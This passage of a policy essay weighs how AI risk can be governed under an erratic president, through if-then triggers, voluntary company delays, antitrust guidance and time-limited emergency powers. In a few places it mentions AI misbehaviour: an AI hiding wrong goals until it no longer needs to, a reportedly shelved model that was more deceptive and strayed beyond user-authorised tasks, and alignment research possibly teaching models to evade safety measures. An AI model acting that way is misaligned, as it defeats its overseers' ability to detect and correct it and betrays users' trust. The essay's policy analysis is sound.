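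Most of their proposals would require little effort. Winter and Bullock estimate that the Biden administration's proposed rule on reporting safety tests would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea. But the government abandoned the rule after Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which shows how easily a president can stop this kind of preparation.

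Winter and Bullock respond to the objection that governments will misuse what they build. They address the worry that new powers will tempt regulators to act too soon by arguing that Congress and the White House can supervise agencies. Such supervision works against an overeager agency but does not help when the White House is the source of the problem.

They take more seriously the danger that a government could use AI to punish opponents or entrench itself, so they do not recommend expanding emergency powers such as those in the Defense Production Act. They favour capacities that are much more useful for protecting people than for threatening them. For example, an agency that is very good at testing models can warn of a danger but cannot shut down a company.

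This is a good way to choose among policies, though the dividing line between them can shift. A test result gives a hostile official a ready-made reason to restrict a company, as Amazon's report did in June 2026. Publishing the test methods would make such misuse easier to expose.

### Small, reversible steps

In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann considered how humanity could survive its own technology and rejected every master plan, including banning the dangerous inventions. The best he could recommend was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". Caleb Watney, who leads public policy at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, applies the idea to AI in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*. He wants institutions that can learn quickly and keep their mistakes fixable.

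Watney gives an example of how fast expert opinion can change. A few years ago, AI safety researchers generally wanted developers to train models on alignment research, so that the models would understand what people wanted. The emerging view is that developers should leave it out, because it can also teach models how to evade safety measures. A law that required the original practice would now be doing harm.

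Like Lindblom's "muddling through", this approach makes each mistake less harmful. It also lowers the standard that leaders must meet, since a president can make many poor small decisions without doing permanent damage. But a series of small steps can add up to a change that nobody can reverse. For example, each new military use of AI might look reversible until the armed forces can no longer operate without it.

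Watney does not think small steps will always be enough. Major policy often changes suddenly after a shock. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 led the United States to create NASA and the research agency now called DARPA within a year. Watney therefore wants experts to have detailed proposals with bipartisan support ready before a crisis makes politicians look for them. A prepared proposal gives an erratic leader a better option, and its supporters in the other party may protect it when power changes hands.

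Watney also hopes for officials with prudence, seriousness and courage. So even this modest approach needs some good leadership, though from officials in many offices rather than mainly from one president.

### Triggers agreed in advance

A legislature can make some decisions before a crisis begins. Winter and Bullock suggest "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a stated condition is met. For example, a law could require a developer to limit access to a model if two approved laboratories found that it gave a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. The limits would stay until the developer had effective safeguards. Officials would debate the threshold before anyone knew which company would cross it first, which would leave less room for favouritism.

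The law adds little if the restriction starts only when the president acts. If the restriction starts automatically and the president can lift it only with a published reason, the protection stays in place even when the president does nothing.

Triggers can still fail, for example because their conditions become outdated. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock note that a few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run cost less than $6 million. An agency could update the threshold faster than a legislature, but the agency's head could also change it for bad reasons.

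A trigger also works only if someone can tell when its condition has been met. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a capable AI with the wrong goals might hide them until it no longer needed to. A rule that required clear evidence of such goals might take effect too late.

Politicians may also change the rule as soon as it becomes painful. In 1985 Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which required automatic spending cuts if the federal deficit exceeded yearly targets. Congress loosened the targets in 1987 and replaced the system in 1990. A trigger for AI would face the same pressure if it stopped a popular or profitable model. Even so, an open vote to weaken a rule is easier for the public to notice than an official's decision not to act.

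### Restraint by companies

AI companies can slow down without waiting for the president. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. No particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

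The AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. This is a forecast from a model, but a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay and its competitors have not stopped. The weeks of delay may still be valuable if the company uses them to fix security problems it would otherwise have left in place.

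Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised. The decision shows that internal standards can stop a release even in a close race, though the public waited only weeks for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November.

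Companies could achieve more if they slowed down together, but competition law makes this risky. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. American antitrust law mainly forbids agreements between competitors, so a company takes much less legal risk if it delays its own model independently than if it agrees on a delay with others. But rivals can more easily cancel out the effect of a delay by one company.

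Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption that would let companies discuss safety. Sam Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution makes sense, since companies could use safety talks to keep out new competitors or raise prices. Guidance could allow companies to share test results and security warnings while forbidding agreements on price.

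But guidance would again depend on the president, because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission would write it and a later administration could withdraw it. Private plaintiffs could still sue. A narrow statute would give companies more certainty, although Congress would have to say which kinds of delay it covered.

Restraint by AI companies also depends on their leaders, who can change their minds as abruptly as presidents and face no voters. The White House accord is voluntary, so it does little to change this. Voluntary restraint is most useful for gaining a little time and showing that a precaution is practical, but it is a weak substitute for rules that bind every developer.

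### Emergency powers in erratic hands

All these responses leave a dilemma. A government that can stop a dangerous AI model within hours can also stop a safe one whose developer has annoyed the president. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Winter and Bullock thought the government was abusing its powers, but they acknowledged that in a real emergency people might want it to be able to force a company to change a model.

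Whether a leader should have the power to act quickly depends partly on how often it would be needed and how often it would be misused. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of an emergency in which quick action would prevent 100 units of harm. The power then prevents an average of 5 units of harm a year. If an erratic leader misuses it once every two years and does 12 units of harm each time, misuse causes an average of 6 units of harm a year, and the country is better off without the power.

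Now suppose the power allows only the short pause suggested earlier, which expires after a few days unless another body extends it. Some emergencies would go less well, so quick action might prevent only 80 units of harm. But misuse would end sooner and might do only 3 units of harm. On average, the power would then prevent 4 units of harm a year and cause 1.5. The time limit helps because most of the benefit of emergency action comes early, while the harm from misuse grows the longer it lasts.

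The numbers are invented, and the result changes if a single misuse can do permanent damage. For example, a leader with a few days of control over an advanced AI system might copy it or give it secret instructions. Granting the power to stop a model is therefore much safer than granting the power to take it over. Aschenbrenner expected the leading AI projects to be put under one command, as happens in *AI 2027*. The same reasoning counts against doing this unless strong checks are in place first.

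Winter and Bullock suggest one such check, which is to require governments to use AI systems that refuse illegal orders. An official who wanted to misuse AI would then need human helpers, some of whom might refuse or report the misuse. But after the appeals court's ruling against Anthropic, the Pentagon might designate the supplier of such a system a supply-chain risk, so Congress would probably have to protect these refusals explicitly.

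Limits on power do not solve the opposite problem of a leader who does nothing in a real emergency. Automatic triggers, state laws and companies' own precautions can partly make up for this inaction at home. They cannot replace an agreement with China, which only the president can negotiate for the United States. Other people can build the inspection devices, draft the terms and keep scientists in both countries talking. This would let a willing president act quickly, but the work could still go unused for four years if the president does not want an agreement.
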